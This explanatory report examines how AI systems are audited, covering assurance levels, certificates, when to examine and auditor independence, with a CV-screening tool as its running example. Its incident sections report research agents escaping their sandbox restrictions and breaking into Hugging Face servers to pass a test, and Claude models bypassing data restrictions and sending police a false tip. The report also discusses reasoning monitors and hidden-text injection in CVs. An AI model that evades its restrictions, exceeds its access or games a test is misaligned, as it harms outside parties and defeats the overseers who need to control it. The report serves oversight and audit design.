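| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the right to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; research on model internals; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
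| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams | Checks built into hardware; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ most in what the reader must still take on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the reader need only assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 uses ideas from the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

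In terms of the audit risk model, each level lists the kinds of error that the auditor's work should catch, but gives no probability of missing them. A financial auditor would want that probability, but probably no one can honestly offer it at present.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

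The scale is for companies that develop frontier models, so the CV tool's maker would not get a level. But if the tool runs on a frontier model, Brundage and colleagues think an audit of the tool would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues write that some very recent assessments are already at AAL-1. A review from October 2025 is an example of work close to that level. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company then asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the argument.

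METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has several features of AAL-1. It covered particular models and Anthropic's use of them, METR saw limited non-public material, and its conclusion depended heavily on Anthropic's account of the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

In one respect the review falls short of the AAL-1 description, which includes running private tests. METR distinguished its work here from a full third-party assessment, in which it would have built up its own case for or against safety. Instead it criticised the case that Anthropic presented. This makes it a good example of the accountants' model, with a responsible party's claim, a practitioner and a public that relies on the conclusion, but a reader who took it for an independent investigation of the models would be mistaken. (Three METR employees were also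 among the many contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper.)

Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could comment on whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. Without such a check, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument.

Anthropic explains in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it undertook the exercise partly to try out a process of internal and external review that could later validate a case its safety policy depended on. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the exercise as the first time a model developer had made "something like a safety case for a model".

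The process happened again in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, but this time there was more than one version of the report. METR reviewed a draft dated 11 February and another that it received on 3 March. It published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences, and promised an updated review if changes in Anthropic's final public version affected its opinions (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March draft, found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help. Readers need to know which version was reviewed, because otherwise a company could revise its report after the review and still cite the approval.

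### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Most buyers of AI products are more likely to see a certificate than to read a forty-page review. The certificate is often for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Accredited certification for this standard is fairly new. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB approved the first certifier, the audit firm Schellman, in September 2024.

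*ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an online guide to the standard, describes the audit cycle. In the first stage, auditors review the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready. In the second, they check whether staff follow those documents. Surveillance audits follow, each covering about a third of the management system, and in the third year the auditors re-examine all of it. The standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify including or excluding each one.

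If the software company held this certificate, the employer would know that outsiders had found a working system for managing AI, in which somebody is responsible for risks, staff assess the effects of their systems, internal auditors check the work, and managers review the results. This is useful to know about a supplier, especially one whose product will change many times during the contract.

The certificate still doesn't show whether the CV tool is fair or accurate, because the standard sets no maximum gap between men and women and no limit on wrongful rejections. The company decides how much risk to accept, so it could record the career-break problem, accept it and keep its certificate. The employer should also check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or product line. According to the guide, companies' lists of the models in scope are typically incomplete.

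### A date or a period

Assurance reports also differ in the time they cover. One example is SOC 2, an examination that American accountants perform on companies that handle other people's data. In a comment letter published by the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, accountants describe it as a report on controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

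The CV tool's contract requires 14 days' notice of every update. A practitioner doing Type 1 work as of 31 December might find a sensible written procedure and a named employee responsible for sending notices, and conclude that the design was fine. A practitioner examining the whole year would find that the company had sent no notice for 2 of its 12 updates. A company that introduced a good control in November could also have a clean report at the end of December and a poor one for the year.

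Neither report covers anything after its end date. If a report on a payroll company with stable software ends in December, a reader can reasonably assume that January will be similar. That assumption is weaker for an AI product, because the supplier may replace the model within days.

### Pairing SOC 2 with tests of AI agents

A SOC 2 examination covers controls, so on its own it provides little evidence of how an AI agent behaves. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced an offering meant to cover both. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*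 (2026).

The two halves cover different things. If the software company turned its CV tool into an agent that also emails applicants and books interviews, a SOC 2 practitioner could examine who can change the agent, whether the company logs the agent's actions and how it protects the stored CVs. A tester working to AIUC-1 could check whether hidden text in a CV makes the agent reveal another applicant's details. The agent might fail that test even if the company's logs are perfect, or pass it today and fail after an engineer changes the agent without permission.

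AIUC-1 had been in use on its own for some months before the partnership. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and obtained the certificate in May, reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests of the agents at least every quarter. Quarterly testing is much more frequent than an annual audit, though an agent can change a good deal in three months. This description comes from Fieldguide's announcement of its own certification, so it is not independent evidence.

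AIUC-1 is a young standard with unusual arrangements. AIUC itself approves the auditors, whereas an outside accreditation body approves the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also carries out the technical testing, while the auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA opened a consultation later the same month on revising the SOC 2 criteria. Readers comparing SOC 2 reports from different years should therefore check which edition of the criteria each practitioner used.

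In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC recommended giving banks examples of the evidence and decision records to expect when an AI system needs closer independent review.

The seller chooses which agent to submit for AIUC-1, and the standard doesn't define what an agent is. If the software company had its customer-service chatbot certified, it could truthfully advertise an AIUC-1 certificate on the web page that sells the CV tool, even though nobody had tested the CV tool. The employer should therefore look for the agent's name and version on the certificate, and for the date of the latest tests.

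## When to examine: before release, after it or throughout

The employer could have somebody examine the CV tool before buying it, after a year of use, or every week. The timing affects what an examination can find and what anyone can do about it. While the tool is still being planned, the software company can change any part of it but has little evidence to guide the changes. After a year of use there is plenty of evidence, but the tool has already rejected 40,000 people.

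The table follows the tool through the seven stages of its lifecycle.

| Stage | What people can do | Evidence by then | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess whom the tool could harm; audit how the company decided to build it | Past hiring figures, interviews, complaints about earlier tools | Everything, including whether to build it |
| Data and training | Test unfinished versions; assess the training data; audit how staff labelled past applicants as good or bad | Old applications, labels, early scores | The data, the labels and the design |
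| Internal use | Test the tool on the software company's own applicants; assess the risks to them; audit who may use it | Real scores, but from one company and a few kinds of job | Nearly everything, though the company's own applicants bear any mistakes |
| Release | Test the finished system; assess the remaining risks; audit it against the contract; give the employer assurance about the company's claims | Full test results and the employer's planned cut-off | The cut-off, the safeguards and the launch date; a new model would be expensive |
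| Operation | Test new cases; assess complaints; audit a year's records; give assurance for a period | 50,000 real applications a year, appeals, recruiters' habits | The cut-off, the appeals procedure and future versions, but few past rejections |
| Modification | Repeat earlier tests; reassess if the use changes; audit the update notices; renew or withdraw assurance | Results from before and after the change | The change itself, which the company can delay or reverse |
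| Retirement | Assess the replacement; audit what happens to the stored CVs | The tool's whole history | What the company keeps and what the next tool inherits |

Some evidence can be collected only for a limited time. If the employer wants to know whether the tool chooses better than its recruiters did, it must record their choices before introducing the tool. Once recruiters stop reading the CVs below the cut-off, the employer has no recruiter decisions on those CVs to compare with the tool's.

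### Looking back and looking ahead

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes retrospective audits from prospective ones. A retrospective audit evaluates how a system has behaved. It may respond to a particular event, recur at intervals or run continuously. A prospective audit either takes place before deployment or tests the system on situations that haven't arisen yet.

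By this definition, a prospective audit can take place years after release. If the employer has used the tool only for office jobs and now wants to use it to hire nurses, an auditor could test it on invented nursing CVs first. Retrospective audits can also cover the time before release. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a set of recommendations from a University of Tokyo study group, suggests that an auditor who arrives after release may need to review the testing and planning, because the decision to build the system at all may have been a mistake.

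A retrospective audit can't cover what hasn't happened. If only five nurses applied last year, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the year's records about how the tool treats nurses. A prospective audit can cover situations that haven't happened yet, but only those the auditor thinks of. Cen and Alur point out that black-box access is enough for a prospective audit, whereas a retrospective one usually needs the company's records.

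A contract that requires "an annual audit" should therefore specify which kind. Otherwise, an auditor could meet that requirement by reading last year's records, even if the employer was about to use the tool on a new group of people.

### The case for testing before release

Harm is usually easiest to prevent before release. If a tester finds that the upload form garbles two-column CVs, the software company can repair it with a few days of engineering work. If nobody finds the fault until the end of the first year, about 150 people will have lost a fair chance at a job, and other people will hold those jobs. Some releases are also permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so if someone later discovered that the model helps people make weapons, it would be too late for a remedy.

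Approval also gives the examiner leverage. A company waiting to launch loses money every week, so it has a strong reason to answer questions and fix what the examiner finds. The examiner has less leverage after the launch. The employer may have cut its recruitment team because it has the tool, and a regulator that ordered it to stop would leave it with nobody to read 50,000 CVs. Adam Schiff, a US senator, makes a related point about laws in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He argues that Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and that it must not repeat the mistake with AI.

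In pre-release testing, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But the launch date puts pressure on examiners, who may have only a week to examine a model that took months to build. Approval also applies only to the version they examined and the uses anticipated at the time.

An employer can partly solve the last problem with a trial. For a month, the tool could score every CV while recruiters kept reading them all without seeing the scores. About 4,200 people would apply, roughly 83 of them with two-column CVs. If the tool wrongly rejected 15% of those, the employer would find about 12 mistakes by comparing the scores with the recruiters' choices, and no applicant would have missed out on a job because of them. The trial couldn't show whether recruiters would trust the scores too much, because they wouldn't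 be using them.

### When "before release" is too late

The argument for testing before release depends on the assumption that a system does little harm until then. That assumption is reasonable for a CV tool on a developer's laptop, but poor for AI agents that can write code, use tools and work for days inside the company that built them.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several research models that OpenAI began training in May and June 2026 and did not intend to release. In many of the training exercises, OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways round both restrictions. An internal team noticed signs of this in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team closed the routes it knew about, and the company resumed testing. The people leading that response did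 not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

By 8 July, agents taking a test of hacking skills were in contact again. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find ways to pass the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. Agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

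Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 20 July its staff linked the alert to the break-in. The company announced its involvement the next day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

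A check tied to release would not have covered the model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The harm came from the testing itself, which OpenAI does to learn what its models can do and to choose safeguards for release. It ran this test without the full set of safeguards that its public products have. Elsewhere in the company, OpenAI used software to monitor the models' written reasoning, but it did not use that software on this test.

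OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring for these behaviours after it knew what had happened.

The test itself also needed an assessment. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Someone reviewing the plan beforehand could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't solve, and whether it had any acceptable way to give up.

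OpenAI has since required monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also locked away the weights of the main model involved and delayed other training. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

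In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

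*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had been selling the model since 2025. A model can therefore pass every check before release and still cause trouble in a later test.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less like ordinary use, in which customers let Claude browse real sites. Developers will have to learn some of what they want to know from imitation websites, or wait until the product is in use.

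### The case for examining systems in use

One of the main obstacles to assessing AI, according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), is that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. For the CV tool, only real use can show whether recruiters come to treat the score as final, whether applicants learn to hide white text in their CVs, and whether the people it favours turn out to be good at their jobs. The last takes a year or more to find out.

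Real use also produces far more cases than any test. Suppose a fault affects one applicant in 10,000. A tester who ran 3,000 trials would miss it about 74% of the time, but it would occur about five times in a year of ordinary use.

Someone still has to notice those five people, whose CVs no recruiter opens. Examining a system in use works much better when its designers have planned for it by keeping records, offering appeals and having staff read some of the rejected CVs. Otherwise the evidence exists but nobody collects it. There is also the moral objection that applicants did not agree to take part in an experiment. This objection is weak if the system would otherwise never be examined, but strong if a simple test before release would have found the same fault.

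Writers disagree about when outsiders usually examine AI. Ema and colleagues found that external audits mainly took place after development, often on systems already in use, while internal auditors could work at any phase. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluations of the most capable models have mostly taken place before deployment.

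Both can be right, since they describe different work. The Japanese group wrote about audits of business computer systems, and drew on monthly discussions and expert interviews from June 2022 onwards, not on a count of audits. Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests of a few companies' newest models. In both cases, outsiders mostly arrived when the product was finished or nearly finished, and seldom saw the planning or how a developer used its own models.

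Ema and colleagues suggest that external audits may need to include planning and early trials. In their example, a recruitment AI judges applications and recorded interviews, and the auditor checks whether the labels in its training data follow defined criteria and whether several people review them. For a CV tool, an auditor at that stage could ask how the company decides which past applicants to label as good hires. If the company corrects bad labels before training, it avoids having to train the model again.

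### Configuration drift and the case for examining throughout

AI systems change faster than people can write reports about them. Configuration drift is the gap that opens between the system somebody examined and the system people now use. It can open without any change to the model itself. If the CV tool runs on a general-purpose language model, any of these changes could make an earlier result worthless:

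- **A changed prompt.** An engineer adds "prefer steady careers" to the model's standing instructions. Career breaks now cost applicants more than they did in the test.
- **A new tool.** The company lets the model look applicants up online, where it can find their age or religion. The old name test can't detect the effect, because its invented applicants have no online presence.
- **A relaxed filter.** The company loosens a filter that removed hidden text, because it was also deleting some real job titles. Hidden instructions now reach the model.
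- **A new model version.** The supplier replaces the model, and the new one gives slightly lower scores to everybody. The employer's cut-off hasn't moved, but fewer people clear it.

Such changes can have a very large effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. Running the model with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. Someone who had tested only the public configuration would have had little warning of what the model might do in a research setting. The finding also means a developer could lose much of a product's safety by changing the software around the model.

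Some systems also change because they keep learning after release. Ema and colleagues note that the same input can produce different outputs before and after retraining, so a system's accuracy may have changed by the time somebody relies on an audit. The auditor may also struggle to tell whether an output changed because of learning or a bug.

The company can argue that a change, such as a new colour for the upload button, is too trivial to invalidate an earlier result. But it has to make that argument, and somebody has to check it.

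A fault can affect many people before the next annual audit. Suppose an update in January breaks the form for two-column CVs again, and the tool wrongly rejects 15% of them. That is between 12 and 13 people a month, so the fault would affect about 138 people before an auditor arrived 11 months later. If the company had run 20 two-column CVs through the tool after every update, it would have had only about a 4% chance of missing the fault.

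Brundage and colleagues propose examining things more often the faster they change. Governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so an auditor could examine them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as settings and users' behaviour.

They also propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of them changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until somebody has reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if its activities no longer fit it. But AI companies may change their products much more often than aircraft firms do, and nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system must be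 to count as material.

Charnock and colleagues go further for frontier companies and want continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure but not as an equivalent. They also see value in examining models during training. A worrying tendency may appear partway through training and then seem to vanish, so testing only the finished model would miss it. Such tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a launch.

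The practical objection to continuous monitoring is false alarms. Suppose the employer checks every week whether the gap between men's and women's success rates has widened, and sets an alarm that chance alone would trigger one week in twenty. Even if nothing changed, the employer should expect two or three alarms a year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one. For a related reason, Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to change. Monitoring also cannot replace the open-ended assessments that first identify a harm.

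Having an outside evaluator watch the CV tool permanently would also cost too much for what it would add, since automatic tests after each update and a yearly audit would probably catch most of the important problems. Continuous examination is much easier to justify at a company whose agents can get from a test environment into another firm's servers within a few days.

### Which events should trigger a new examination

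A yearly date is easy to put in a contract, but it has no connection to when the tool changes. A better contract would also list the events that require a fresh look, and how much of the earlier work each one puts in doubt. For the CV tool, the list might be:

- The supplier replaces or retrains the model. The company repeats the full set of tests, because any behaviour could have changed.
- The company changes a prompt, filter, connected tool or permission. It repeats the tests that the change could affect, plus a short general check in case it has guessed wrong.
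- The employer moves the cut-off or uses the tool for a new purpose, such as choosing whom to promote. An assessor looks again at who could lose out, even though the software is the same.
- The applicants change. A popular website might start offering a two-column template, so that 20% of CVs use that layout instead of 2%.
- Something goes wrong, or almost does. The review should cover complaints that form a pattern and warnings that staff dismissed, as well as confirmed harm.
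- Somebody finds a flaw in the earlier examination, such as test CVs that had leaked into the training data. The tool hasn't changed in this case, but the grounds for trusting it have.

The company will usually know about a change first, so the contract should require it to tell the examiner beforehand, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend. This requirement won't work if the company hides a change or doesn't recognise that it matters. Charnock and colleagues therefore list unannounced assessments, which start when the evaluator chooses, as an option for frontier companies.

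Near misses deserve particular attention. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May and an outage on 4 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Either could have triggered a wider review if someone with the authority to stop the testing had seen what they had in common.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act combines all three approaches. According to Cen and Alur's summary, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, monitoring afterwards and another assessment whenever somebody substantially modifies them. These rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems such as the CV tool from 2 December 2027, so the Act doesn't require the software company to carry out the assessment before then.

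Under the Act, a system that has drifted needs a new assessment only if it has been "substantially modified". If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Companies therefore don't need a new assessment after every scheduled retraining, but a planned change could have an unplanned effect, which the monitoring would have to catch. An employer that only raised its cut-off would probably not trigger a new assessment either.

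Other laws rely more on fixed intervals. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, so a tool updated 12 times a year may go through 11 of those updates between audits. The Digital Services Act also sets a yearly cycle, as does a new Illinois law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. By contrast, the EU's data protection rules require an organisation to assess high-risk processing of personal data before it starts and again when the risk changes.

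Companies that develop general-purpose models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show how they meet the AI Act's duties. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They also run lighter evaluations at set points, which can come during development, and monitor the model after release. But the full assessment depends on market entry, so a research model that a company keeps for itself might never undergo it.

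In the United States, Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is still a bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing advanced models. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They compare it with two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

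Approval before release would give the regulator the leverage that supporters of early testing want. But it would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI would not have sought approval for a model it did not plan to release. Schiff seems to see the need for more than a check before release. In September he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

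In a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A check before internal use would cover models that never go on sale. It could still have come too late at OpenAI, where agents first got round the restrictions on communication and internet access while their models were in training.

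## Whether an audit must be done by a third party

The employer's contract requires an annual audit of the CV tool but doesn't say who must carry it out. The software company could use its own staff, hire an accounting firm, or open the tool to university researchers with their own funding. All three groups could apply the same criteria to the same evidence. Writers on AI auditing disagree about which of these would count as an audit, and the employer needs to know how far it could rely on each result.

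### Who insists on an outsider

ForHumanity requires an audit to be done by a third party. In its taxonomy, Carrier and Brown object to people calling any close look at an algorithm's fairness an audit, which they call "an audit with a small 'a'". They reserve the word for work that follows the principles of financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues also include a third party in their definition of frontier AI auditing. Both groups have in mind readers who can't see the evidence themselves and must trust someone who has.

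In the internal audit tradition, a company audits its own AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an audit for a company to run during development. The criteria come from the company's declared principles, and each stage produces documents that together make up the report. Internal auditors can see a design while engineers can still change it, and can see things the company would never show an outsider. Companies sometimes drop a product after an internal review. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women, a case reported in 2018.

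NTIA takes a middle position. It accepts self-audits in principle but prefers to reserve the word "audit" for independent work. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) calls both self-assessments and independent evaluations important. Self-assessors have better access, and in 2024 their methods were more mature. NTIA also reports a warning from industry that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their self-assessments. Still, NTIA considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because people may judge their own work too leniently.

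CDEI wanted compliance checks to be independent because outsiders use them to decide whether to trust a system. It did not require independence for open-ended work on risk, though outsiders could still contribute expertise or a fresh view. Under this approach, the software company could run its own workshop on career breaks, and an outsider would check whether the gap between men and women was within the five-point limit. CDEI may have been too relaxed about open-ended work, since an independent assessor might have pushed the organisations that FRA interviewed to look beyond data protection and legal exposure.

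### Who counts as a third party

A contract that asked for a "third-party audit" would still be unclear, because sources define the parties differently. Three more sources disagree about how to classify an accounting firm that the software company hires and pays to audit the CV tool: *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems across industries; *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), which surveys the field; and the paper by Cen and Alur.

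| Source | What the accounting firm is | Who else could do a third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | A third party, if it is independent and the company engages it specifically for the audit | A regulator |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | A second party, because it is a contractor | Researchers, journalists or others with no contract with the company |
| Cen and Alur | An "external" auditor | A regulator, journalist or non-profit that the company did not hire |

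The first two papers define "audit" differently, even though they came out in the same year and Deborah Raji co-wrote both.

The confusion has caused at least one public dispute. The company pymetrics, which sold software for screening job candidates, hired academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then marketed the published result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Raji and colleagues add that the company had helped to frame the questions. The study may have been good evidence with a misleading label, since the academics published their methods in full, which most auditors do not do.

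### Six parts of independence

A reader can learn more by asking six narrower questions than by asking whether the auditor was a third party.

A company that chooses its own auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. The auditor in the audit risk model misses a material error 12.5% of the time. If the software company's claim is false and it takes the claim to three such auditors, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.875³, or about 33%, assuming the auditors make their mistakes independently. The company could then publish only the favorable report. The employer could guard against this by requiring the company to name every auditor it engaged.

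An auditor has a conflict of interest if its fee depends on a favourable result, and a less obvious one if it hopes to be hired again next year. Payment can also be in kind. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A small non-profit might not otherwise have been able to afford that much computing, but the investigators depended on OpenAI for a tool as well as for evidence.

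If the software company sets the scope of the audit, it can limit the audit to single-column CVs and get a clean report from even the most reliable auditor.

A company that controls an auditor's access to records can bias the audit. For example, if an auditor asks for 60 appeals and the company picks which 60 to provide, the sample is biased. The audit report should list anything the auditor requested but did not receive.

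HireVue, which sells tools for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from a consultancy. It then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results.

An accounting firm may be liable for a careless report, whereas employees more often risk punishment for carefully reporting problems at their company. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, and Facebook's reported suppression of internal warnings about bias and misinformation.

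An audit can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. A regulator might choose the auditor while the company decides which files to show, or a company might pay for an audit it cannot edit. Without answers to all six questions, no one can judge how independent "outside" assessors will be, including those called for in the White House accord of September 2026.

### More access, less freedom

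The Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 report, by Bogen, places assessors on a scale of independence. The least independent have direct, privileged access to an organisation or its systems. Credible examiners with little stake in the result are in the middle. The most independent are outsiders who choose their own questions and describe their findings as they see fit. More independent assessors tend to have less access.

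*Who Audits the Auditors?* found the same pattern. It drew on a list of 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work, interviews with ten leading figures, and 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit, including 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. Some people may have been counted in more than one group.

None of the first-party auditors said they lacked the access they needed to data or technical details, compared with 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors. But half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, while 30% of first- and second-party auditors could do so about half the time at most. The direction of these differences is plausible, but the percentages are rough. The groups are so small that one different answer among the 11 third-party auditors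 would move their percentage by about nine points, and most respondents worked in the United States.

Auditors of every kind had trouble getting companies to act. Of 43 who answered, 28 (65%) couldn't get a commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. So an independent auditor who can't force a company to fix problems may achieve less than an employee whom the head of engineering trusts.

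Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare four types of auditor:

| Type | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Works under public scrutiny | Slow to expand | Can build expertise if the public cares about the risk | Legal powers and security clearances |
| Auditor appointed by a public body | Must do good work to be appointed again | Slow, because of public tendering | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
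| Auditor chosen by the auditee | Has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Serves private interests | Immediately available | Knows the product | Full internal access |

These are idealised types. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

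A study of nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, examined when governments do the work themselves. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Governments tended to be more involved where a failure could do great harm to others, where the risks were uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify or where the information was sensitive.

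Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, which need grey-box or white-box access. They suggest that private auditors could do most of the work on governance, security and black-box testing under public supervision, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. The study describes what governments do but did not measure whether the audits worked, so it can't show that copying aviation would make AI safer.

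An auditor has to trade access against freedom mainly when it needs the company's permission to look. A public body with legal powers can have both. But government auditors can still miss things. Although NIST had both access and independence, Raji and colleagues point out that it tested face recognition systems for years and didn't measure how error rates differed between demographic groups until outside researchers drew attention to the problem.

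### What happens when companies choose their own auditors

Many well-established audit systems let companies choose and pay their auditors. Raji and colleagues describe ten American schemes that they class as third-party. In six of them, including those for company accounts, organic food and children's products, the auditee selects and pays the auditor, who must hold some form of accreditation. In the other four, such as nursing home inspections, a regulator selects and pays public inspectors.

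The evidence they collect suggests that the first arrangement makes auditors lenient:

- Car owners who could choose their inspector tended to choose lenient ones, and were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed them.
- Testing stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits.
- An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were gentler with places they had inspected before.

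The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, even though the last finding suggests they should. Auditors who stay longer learn how the company works, and that knowledge could be valuable at an AI company, whose systems may take months to understand.

The best test of these ideas comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants. Under the ordinary rules, each plant hired and paid a private auditor to measure its emissions for the state regulator. About half of the plants stayed under those rules. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

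- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent people to measure a random sample of the emissions again.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

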